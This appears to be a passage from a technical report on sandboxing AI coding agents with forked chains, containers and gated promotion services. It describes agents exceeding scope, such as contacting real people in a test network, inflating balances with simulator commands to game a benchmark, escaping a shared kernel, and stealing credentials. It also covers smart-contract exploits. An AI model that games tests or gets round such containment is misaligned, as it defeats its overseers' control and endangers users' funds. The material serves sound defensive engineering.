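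Tests on a fork may not reveal that sending ether to a test account is dangerous on the live chain. When Hardhat creates a fork, it overwrites the test accounts' balances and code, removing any delegation. Ether sent to a test account therefore stays there on the fork, while a sweeper might take the same payment immediately on the live chain. Thieves compete for accounts whose private keys are public. Li and colleagues found that attackers had delegated one account, a known trap for people tempted to take its funds, to sweepers 96,745 times in ten months as they replaced one another's code.

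A release script can check for the published addresses and stop if it finds one. Hardhat also suggests labelling these accounts "Hardhat - Unsafe" in a wallet.

### Services outside the fork

A blockchain application usually includes ordinary software that the fork doesn't copy. Suppose the lending service has a bookkeeping program that watches the contract and marks loans as repaid in the customer database. Somebody connects this program to the fork to test the whole system, but leaves it connected to the live database. If the agent then gives a borrower's account 50 simulated ether on the fork and repays a loan with it, the company's records will show that a real customer has repaid 50 ether.

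The real blockchain is unaffected, and resetting the fork doesn't correct the database. Other services could do more damage, for instance by paying out money from a bank account when a deposit appears on the fork. Tenderly advises customers who demonstrate an application on a fork to set up separate copies of the application's other components, such as the server and the index of blockchain data, and connect those to the fork. The lending service would need a test database, a simulation of its bank and an email program that doesn't send anything. Giving the fork its own chain ID adds some protection, because the live bookkeeping program can refuse to start on any chain whose ID isn't 1.

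### How old data and simulated time mislead a test

By the time the company makes its change on the live chain, that chain will have moved past block N. Prices may be different, and another team may have upgraded a contract that the service depends on. The company can reduce the risk by repeating the test on a new fork shortly before the release.

Some hosted forks try to stay current with the live chain, which can make their data inconsistent. With Tenderly's "State Sync", a value updates from the live chain until a transaction on the fork changes it, and then keeps its local value. Suppose the lending contract stores each customer's deposit and the total of all deposits, which is 500 ether. The agent deposits 1 ether on the fork, so the fork's total becomes 501 and stops updating from the live chain. Customers then deposit another 30 ether on the live chain. Their individual deposits appear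 on the fork, but the total there stays at 501 although the deposits add up to 531. A test that compares the two would report a fault in a correct contract.

Simulated time can mislead too. Ethereum adds a block roughly every 12 seconds, while a fork normally adds one for each transaction. If the lending contract measured time in blocks, eight days on the live chain would be about 57,600 blocks. An agent that moved the fork's clock forward by eight days and made a withdrawal would add only one or two blocks and see almost no interest. It might then change a correct formula. The agent has to advance the block number as well as the clock in such a test.

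The balance an agent reads may also differ from the amount it withdraws. On a Tenderly fork, a read against the latest block uses that block's timestamp. If nobody has used the fork since Friday, a balance check on Monday includes interest only up to Friday, but a withdrawal immediately afterwards also includes the weekend's interest.

### Competitors and contracts that notice a test

On the live network, unlike on a fork, others can often see a transaction before it enters a block and get their own in first. In *A Methodology for Replicating Historical Exploits on EVM-Compatible Blockchains*, Chen, Kemper and colleagues criticise the usual way of testing security tools on a fork because the fork does not produce blocks continuously, as the live network does. Their method reruns old attacks in new blocks, but it also leaves out congestion, fees and competition among waiting transactions.

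Suppose the lending service wants to sell 100,000 tokens that a borrower pledged, through an exchange pool with 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 tokens. On the fork, the sale brings in 90.91 ether, ignoring fees. On the live network, it could go like this:

1. A competitor sees the waiting sale, sells 100,000 tokens first and receives the 90.91 ether.
2. The service's sale goes through at the lower price and brings in 75.76 ether.
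3. The competitor buys back 100,000 tokens for 75.76 ether and keeps the difference of 15.15 ether, which is exactly what the service has lost.

The service can protect itself by setting a minimum price in the transaction. If that minimum is 90 ether, the exchange cancels the sale in the second step.

Some contracts also check the conditions they run under. Chen and colleagues explain that thieves often write their attack contracts to work only for a certain sender or at a certain time, so that rivals can't copy the attack. A malicious contract could use a similar check to pass a test, for example by paying out when the chain ID is 31337 and keeping the money when it is 1. The separate ID that prevents replay would then let the contract detect the test. An agent can repeat the test with chain ID 1, provided its workspace has no live keys.

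### A transaction preview that went out of date

Many wallet programs simulate a transaction and show the user its expected result before asking for a signature. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that a user lost 143.45 ether, about $460,895, to an attack on this feature. According to SC Media's *Transaction simulation spoofing attack targets cryptocurrency wallets*, such attacks use a website that imitates a legitimate service and offers the visitor a small payment, which appears in the wallet's preview. The attacker then changes the contract's stored data before the transaction runs, so the signed transaction empties the victim's wallet.

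The simulation in such an attack is accurate when the wallet runs it. An agent that tests a transaction on a fork and signs it ten minutes later has the same weakness, and probably a longer gap between testing and signing than a person who reads a preview and clicks. Testing again immediately before signing shortens the gap but can't close it. A limit that the live chain enforces is more reliable. For example, a smart-contract wallet that holds the company's ether can check its own balance at the end of a transaction and cancel the whole transaction if too much has gone.

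### EVMbench's empty chain

A benchmark can avoid the dangers of a live endpoint by not forking a chain. EVMbench, which OpenAI published with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm on 18 February 2026, tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 flaws from 40 security audits. In the exploit test, the software starts an empty Anvil chain, publishes the flawed contracts on it and lets the agent attack them. The software then replays the agent's transactions in a separate container to check whether the theft worked. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, a model from about six months earlier.

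The software also blocks "unsafe" requests. Without this filter, an agent could raise its own balance with a simulator command like `anvil_setBalance` instead of finding a flaw, and the test would no longer measure its skill.

An empty chain needs no upstream endpoint, so the containers can run without internet access, which prevents transactions from reaching a live chain. Every run also starts from the same small set of contracts. However, the test lacks the live chain's data. OpenAI acknowledges that some tasks need imitation contracts and that the test doesn't cover attacks that depend on precise timing or on more than one blockchain.

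In March, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tried the harder setting in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 real attacks that happened after all the models they tested had been released, and gave agents a fork from one block before each attack. Five combinations of model and harness each tried all 22, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent in a separate detection test identified 65% of the flaws.

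The missing live data can't explain the whole difference from 71.0%, because Peng and colleagues' agents also had no hints, had to acquire the tokens they needed, and couldn't have read about the attacks in training. In EVMbench's own experiments, hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Mythos Preview's results in SCONE-bench show that later agents can do much better on forks, so the zero is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. It is still a good reason not to assume that success on an empty chain will carry over to a live one.

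OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, criticised EVMbench's data. Most of the flaws came from public audits in 2024 and 2025, which the models may have read during training. OpenZeppelin's researchers also examined some of the newer audits and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit. In one, an attacker could supposedly replay signed payment vouchers on another network, but the contract's signatures already included the chain ID. Another relied on an arithmetic error that the contract's programming language detects automatically.

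OpenZeppelin is developing its own AI security tools, so it has an interest in the standard that others use. But it gives technical reasons that others can check against the code. The invalid entries mainly distort the detection score, because an agent loses marks for failing to report a flaw that doesn't exist. Forking wouldn't have solved either problem, because an agent can still remember old attacks and a fork doesn't correct mistaken audit findings.

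### Two flaws found on a fork and used on the live chain

A flaw that an agent finds on a fork also exists in the live contract until somebody fixes it. In October 2025 Xiao and colleagues, who built SCONE-bench, looked for unknown flaws in recent contracts on Binance Smart Chain. From more than 9.4 million contracts from the previous six months, they selected the 2,849 tokens that people were trading and that had public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each made one attempt at every contract, only in simulation, and found the same two flaws, worth $3,694 in total.

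One contract had a function that was supposed to estimate a user's reward, but its programmers had forgotten to make it read-only, so each call credited the caller with extra tokens. The agent called it repeatedly and sold the tokens for a simulated profit of about $2,500. The researchers got no answer from the developers and began to arrange a rescue with SEAL, a group of security volunteers. Before they finished, an anonymous, well-meaning hacker took the money that was at risk and returned it to its owners.

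The other contract collected trading fees for token creators. If a creator hadn't named a recipient, anyone could name themselves and withdraw the fees. The researchers found no way to contact the developer. Four days after the agents found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

Xiao and colleagues describe the attacker as independent, and there is no sign that anything leaked from their experiment, but the theft confirms that the agents' discovery worked outside the simulator. The search was barely profitable at the time. GPT-5's run over all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1,738 per flaw found, and each flaw brought in $1,847 on average. The researchers expected that cost to fall quickly, and attackers can also save money by skipping contracts unlikely to have a flaw.

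An attack script from a fork is therefore as sensitive as a password. Suppose the lending service's agent discovers that somebody could manipulate the exchange price and borrow all 500 ether. It writes a test that carries out the attack on the fork, commits the test and opens a pull request in the company's public repository. Anyone who reads the request can run the attack with a flash loan before the administrator signs a fix. The company should keep such results in a private repository until it has fixed the live contract. If the flaw is in somebody else's contract, it helps to decide before the test whom to tell, because the developer may be impossible to reach.

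## Which approach stops which failure, and how can they be combined?

A git branch, a container and a forked chain protect different things, and none prevents every kind of harm an agent can do. In the table, "prevented" means the agent can't cause the harm as long as the condition holds. "Limited" means the harm becomes smaller or less likely, and "unaffected" means the approach makes no real difference.

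| Failure | Git branch | Container | Forked chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Limited, if the server protects `main` and somebody tests the change | Limited, because the code can damage only what is in the container until its release | Limited, for smart contracts only, if a test triggers the fault |
| Deletion of other files | Unaffected | Prevented, if the files are absent or read-only and the kernel and runtime have no flaw | Unaffected |
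| Use of a live credential | Unaffected | Prevented, if the agent can't get one from a file, a variable or a broker | Unaffected |
| Attacks on outside systems | Unaffected | Prevented, if there is no route out, even through a permitted service | Unaffected |
| Harmful live transaction | Unaffected | Prevented, if the agent has no live key and no broker signs for it | Limited, because changes stay local unless a live key is within reach |
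| Harm at promotion | Limited, if a person reviews the change before the merge | Unaffected | Limited, if the rehearsal uses recent data |
| Misleading test result | Unaffected | Unaffected, and sometimes worse | Limited, because the contracts and balances are real but out of date |

A container prevents an agent from misusing live credentials only if all of them stay outside it, because a token like the one at PocketOS would grant the same access from inside the container.

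A forked chain limits harmful live transactions but does not fully prevent them. Changes the agent makes on the fork stay off the live chain, but a real key or a replayed transaction can still affect it.

A container gives the strongest protection of the three while the agent works, but none at promotion, when the company takes the code out of the container and uses it. It can also make test results less reliable, because an agent without a network connection has to test against an imitation of the payment company, and an imitation that accepts every payment will hide a mistake.

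### What a fresh copy costs

| | Git branch | Container | Forked chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it copies | Source code that git tracks | System files from an image, plus whatever the developer adds | The ledger at block N, fetched as needed |
| What it shares | The machine, its network and the `.git` directory | The host's kernel, mounted folders and open connections | The live endpoint and the machine it runs on |
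| How to reset it | Go back to an earlier commit | Delete it and start another from the image | Return to a snapshot or reload block N |
| Main cost | Reviewing and merging | Setting up tools, data and network rules | Access to an endpoint, and slow first reads |
| Resemblance to production | Same code, no live data | Same programs, if the image matches the server | Same contracts and balances, no competitors |

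Going back to an earlier commit is the least thorough reset. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five kinds of failed agent step and checked in 15 trials whether work could continue after a reset. `git reset` left a median of 73 differences in the files, and work could not continue in any trial. Adding `git clean` removed the leftover files, but three trials still failed because git had not restored file permissions.

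The copies also differ in speed. Zhao timed several ways to copy a 78-megabyte project of 1,000 files. A new git worktree took 125 milliseconds on a Mac and used another 79 megabytes, while a copy-on-write clone took 6.3 milliseconds. The difference matters mainly to an agent that tries hundreds of alternatives and goes back after each one.

### Realism and isolation

Adding production's data, services and network connections makes a test copy more realistic, but each can also cause failures. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute opened its test network so that agents would work under realistic conditions, and some agents then contacted real people.

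*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot of a container before running each of an agent's commands in it, and records the files and network connections involved. An approver then decides whether the effects fit the user's task, and can have the container restored to the snapshot. The system keeps the network off because restoring the snapshot can't undo effects outside the container. It still reports each attempted connection and the files the program read beforehand, so the approver can notice an attempted leak before any data gets out.

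*Shall We Approve?* argues that a system could allow access to package registries without breaking rollback, because the downloads land in the container. Restoring the snapshot undoes those changes, but it can't undo the leak of a secret such as a password, which a request can send out in its URL.

GitHub faced a similar choice when it designed Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents in its CI pipelines. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility" for agents that hold no secrets. These agents still need compilers and other tools, and installing them all in the agent's container would have meant opening the firewall to more addresses. GitHub instead lets the agent read the virtual machine's whole file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This gives the agent a realistic set of tools, but it can also read any sensitive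 folder GitHub forgot to cover.

Tests get much of their necessary realism from data, which a company can copy into the workspace without giving the agent a way out. The lending service can provide a database branch with invented names and a fork whose endpoint answers only read requests. Outside services are harder to copy. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic Data Environments* that these services could offer separate versions of their data for trials, or that developers could replay recorded responses.

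Some conditions, such as competition between waiting transactions, exist only in production. To test those with little money at risk, the company could publish a second copy of its contract on the live chain, put in 0.1 ether of its own and make a few withdrawals. If the new formula is faulty, the company can lose only the 0.1 ether, about $230 at April 2026 prices, and the transaction fees, because the depositors' 500 ether stay in the original contract.

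### Copying files, processes and databases together

An agent's work is usually spread over several programs, and a reset that misses one of them leaves the others inconsistent. Ang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database's structure into a Python session and then tries out different structures. Resetting only the database leaves the abandoned structure in the Python session, while resetting only Python leaves the trial changes in the database, where they affect the next attempt.

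Ang and colleagues built Checkpoint-lite, a tool that uses a database's or file system's own branching where it exists and has the operating system copy the rest. In preliminary tests, it saved 1 gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for Podman and CRIU, a common Linux tool for saving running programs.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and clones a whole running container, with its programs, memory, files and internal network. It extends gVisor, whose second kernel already tracks all of these in one ordinary program, so the system needs no administrator rights. Cloning a session of a chip-design program took 1.03 seconds, while saving and reloading it took 86.5 seconds. After some work in each, six clones used 12.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 27.9 for six separate copies.

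Cloning such a container would presumably also copy any test database or Anvil fork running in it. The lending service's agent could then try three interest formulas side by side, each with its own customers and its own 500 ether. Guo and colleagues measured speed and memory on two chip-design programs, but they did not test whether an agent in one clone could break into another. All the clones depend on the same underlying program.

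*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) clones containers to train agents faster. While the model is still producing its next command, the system predicts that command and runs it in a clone, which it discards if the prediction is wrong. Together with sharing memory and reusing earlier results, this shortened the agents' practice runs by 23%. Running commands early is safe only if their effects stay in the clone, because restoring a workspace "cannot undo effects outside its boundary".

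*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) adds a rule for agents that try several solutions in parallel. The system accepts the first solution to be committed and invalidates the others, so parts of different solutions can't get mixed together. Creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds. According to Guo and colleagues, the system copies files but not the memory of running programs.

Databases are still the slow part. Ang and colleagues tested five database systems on the rapid branching that agents do when searching for a solution, and none completed the benchmark. Neon, a hosted database with built-in branching, completed 3% of the steps in a 1,000-step search because it limits how many branches can exist at once. The lending service's agent needs only a few branches, so this limit wouldn't affect it.

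Companies already sell a simpler combination. Neon describes how Replit, a platform for building applications with an agent, can show an earlier version of a project by restoring the code, the agent's memory and a database branch from the same moment. The branch is separate from production, so viewing the old version can't damage live data. An actual rollback is less complete. According to Replit's documentation, it leaves the development database unchanged unless the user chooses to include that database, and the user has to restore the production database separately.

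Neon also explains how other platforms can build this kind of version history, and says they often restore the snapshot onto the production branch. For the lending service, this would return the live records to an earlier date and erase every loan recorded since. The company should restore to a separate branch first and copy back only what it needs.

### Aegis OS

Aegis OS, which Zhao published in October 2026, combines a disposable copy of the project with secrets that the agent never holds. It works with existing coding agents:

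1. When a session starts, Aegis makes a copy-on-write clone of the developer's project.
2. The agent edits files and runs commands in the clone without asking for approval. Bubblewrap or Seatbelt confines the commands.
3. In place of a real token, the agent has a placeholder such as `$AOS_SECRET_GH`. When it sends a request with the placeholder, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, the type of request and the exact path, and scans the request for leaked secrets. Only then does the proxy insert the real token.
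4. When the agent finishes, Aegis merges its changes with any that others have made and asks a person to approve the result.

The developer can also approve an hour's worth of results in advance, which Zhao calls a lease. Even with a lease, Aegis requires separate approval for changes to git hooks, pipeline files or build scripts, because other programs run those automatically.

The design is meant to reduce approval prompts, which people tend to click through when there are too many. Zhao measured the prompts in two ways. In the first experiment, a script replayed 50 programming jobs of 30 tool calls each. The second applied the same kinds of rules to the logs of 52 real sessions. These are the shares of calls that would have stopped for approval:

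| Rule | Scripted jobs (1,500 calls) | Real sessions (28,087 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | 57.3% | 53.3% |
| Ask, except for listed safe actions | 45.3% | 28.5% |
| Copy and sandbox, one approval per result | 3.3% (Aegis) | 5.0% (a simpler system) |
| Aegis with leases | 0.07% | 1.1% |

Zhao's headline figure, that agents interrupt their users on 45–57% of tool calls, comes from the scripted jobs and depends on the mix of actions in the script. The real sessions give a better idea of everyday work, though they all come from one organisation. In those sessions, a plain copy and a sandbox would already have removed about nine in ten prompts. Leases remove most of the rest, but they also reduce review. In the scripted test, one approval covered all 50 jobs, so 49 of the results could reach the developer's project without anyone reviewing them.

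Zhao also ran 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories, such as stealing passwords, planting hooks and overwriting a colleague's work. Aegis blocked all 80 on both macOS and Linux. A sandbox like those built into current coding agents, which lets the agent edit the original project, allowed 68 attacks to succeed with the network on and 48 with it off.

Zhao wrote each attack to test a particular defence and acknowledges that the result doesn't rule out attacks nobody thought of. Even if the 80 attacks had been a random sample, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 4%.

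An early version of the Linux test also gave a false pass. A configuration error had hidden every workspace from the sandbox, and attacks on files and passwords failed because hardly anything in the sandbox worked. Zhao found the error and repeated the tests. A sandbox test therefore needs at least one legitimate task that must succeed.

Aegis protects only what passes through it, so the user has to disable or redirect the agent's own tools for running commands. An agent that is allowed to write GitHub issues can still paste the company's source code into one, because the scan looks for passwords and keys, not source code. A malicious line in an ordinary source file can still do damage when the developer runs the program outside Aegis. Zhao has not yet connected Aegis to working microVMs, and Aegis does not copy databases or blockchains, so the lending service would have to add those parts.

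### A promotion service for the lending company

The lending service can combine all three approaches. The agent works on the `daily-interest` branch in a container with no live credentials. A second container holds the test database, and a third runs the fork, which has chain ID 31337 and a read-only connection. SCONE-bench also combined forks with containers.

A promotion service on another machine holds the three live credentials (the website token, the database password and the administrator's key). The agent can send this service a request, but it can't log in to the machine or change the service's rules.

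GitHub's Agentic Workflows already handle changes to repositories in this way. While the agent runs, it can read the repository but can only queue its proposed changes. After it finishes, a series of checks removes types of change the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and strips out secrets and unwanted links. Separate jobs with write permission then make the remaining changes. According to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent can't modify the repository directly. It could still get a harmful change through the queue, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations merge pull requests automatically.

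Cordon applies the same idea to a whole task. It keeps local changes in a temporary copy and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox until it has checked everything together. This helps when each step looks harmless on its own. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and send the summary to the team's chat. Cordon records that the summary came from the log and can stop the message.

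In a test with 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45, while imitations of existing defences stopped it in 14. Chen, Dong and colleagues designed both the tasks and the imitations, so the result is stronger evidence that Cordon's mechanism works than of how much it improves on existing defences. They acknowledge that Cordon can't undo an effect after releasing it.

For the lending service, the checks could look like this:

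| Step | What the service checks | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | It reruns the tests on the merged code in a new container without secrets. It confirms that a person approved exactly this commit, and requires a separate approval for pipeline files and build scripts | Yes, by reverting the commit, although anything the released code has already done remains |
| Database change | It runs the migration on a new branch of today's database, shows sample customers before and after, and counts the changed records. It refuses deletions and takes a backup | Partly. Removing a new column is easy, but restoring the backup loses later entries |
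| Live transaction | It builds the contract from the approved commit and tries the switch on a fork from a recent block. It checks the chain ID, recipient, function, nonce and maximum fee, and two people approve before it signs | No. Another transaction can bring back the old formula, but not the ether paid out in the meantime |

The service has to build the transaction itself, because a person can't easily tell whether the compiled code in a finished transaction matches the source they reviewed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) recommends showing an agent's effects, making them reversible and stopping irreversible ones before they happen. It proposes this for files but suggests the same principles may suit other systems.

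One day after the switch, the contract should owe its depositors about 500.07 ether in total. If the formula omits the division by 365, the total on the fork will be 525 ether. The service can reject any total above 500.1 without anyone having to read the formula.

The order of the steps matters too, because no single command changes the website, the database and the contract together:

1. Merge and release the website's new code with the new balances hidden.
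2. Add a column for daily interest to the database and fill it in.
3. Publish the new calculation on the live chain and sign the transaction that switches the contract to it.
4. Show customers the new balances.

If either of the first two steps goes wrong, the company can undo both before the contract has changed. It takes the irreversible step only after every check that can be run in advance has passed. If the website shows wrong figures in the last step, the company can hide them again within minutes.

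The service might also crash just after it submits the transaction, before it can confirm whether the transaction went through. In that situation, Cordon resends an effect only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. On Ethereum, the service can safely resubmit the identical signed transaction, because the network accepts each nonce only once. But it must check what happened to the first transaction before signing a new one with the next nonce, or it might carry out the same action twice.

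The company can also limit losses from a mistake by capping withdrawals in the contract. With a total cap of 20 ether a day, a faulty formula could pay out only 20 ether on the first day instead of all 500, and the administrator would have time to switch back. The cap would inconvenience large depositors, and the company would have to build it into the contract in advance.

Human or automated review is probably the weakest of these checks. In Winninger's experiment, a small model reviewed about 500 lines of code with 11 planted backdoors and found six. With stricter coding rules and a tool for looking up documentation, it found ten. The improvement is uncertain, because in an earlier version of the test, with a different prompt, the model did better without the rules and tool. Even the best result missed a backdoor, so there is good reason for the service to check the resulting balances as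 well as the code.

### Why the layers have to be independent

Several layers of protection are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the container's network rule fails to stop a harmful connection once in 1,000 runs, and a firewall on another machine also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same run once in a million runs:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

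Now suppose the same script configures both, and once in 10,000 runs it opens both by mistake. The chance that the connection gets out is the chance of that mistake plus the chance that both layers fail without it:

1/10,000 + 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1.01/10,000

The shared script makes the whole arrangement about 100 times less safe, although it fails less often than either layer. Improving the layers then barely helps:

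| Arrangement (invented figures) | Failures in a million runs |
|---|---|
| One layer | 1,000 |
| Two independent layers | 1 |
| Two layers with a shared script | About 101 |
| The same, with each layer ten times more reliable | About 100 |
| The same, with only the script ten times more reliable | About 11 |

To find out which parts of Aegis were necessary, Zhao switched them off one at a time and repeated the 80 attacks. With the operating system's sandbox off, all ten attacks succeeded in each of three categories: writing outside the workspace, stealing passwords and sending data out. Aegis has separate rules for the three categories, but the same sandbox enforces them all, so one flaw in the sandbox could defeat all three.

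If the lending service's containers run on one host, they share a kernel. An agent that took over the kernel could get around the fork's read-only filter and read the address of the live endpoint, but it wouldn't have the administrator's key as long as the promotion service runs on a different machine with a different login. If the developer uses one password for both machines, an agent that finds it can get past every check.

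The same misunderstanding can also affect every check. If the agent mistakes 5% for the daily rate, it will probably make the same error in both the formula and its test, so the test will pass in the container, on the fork and in the promotion service. A person therefore has to work out the figure of 500.07 ether from the company's terms, without looking at the agent's code.
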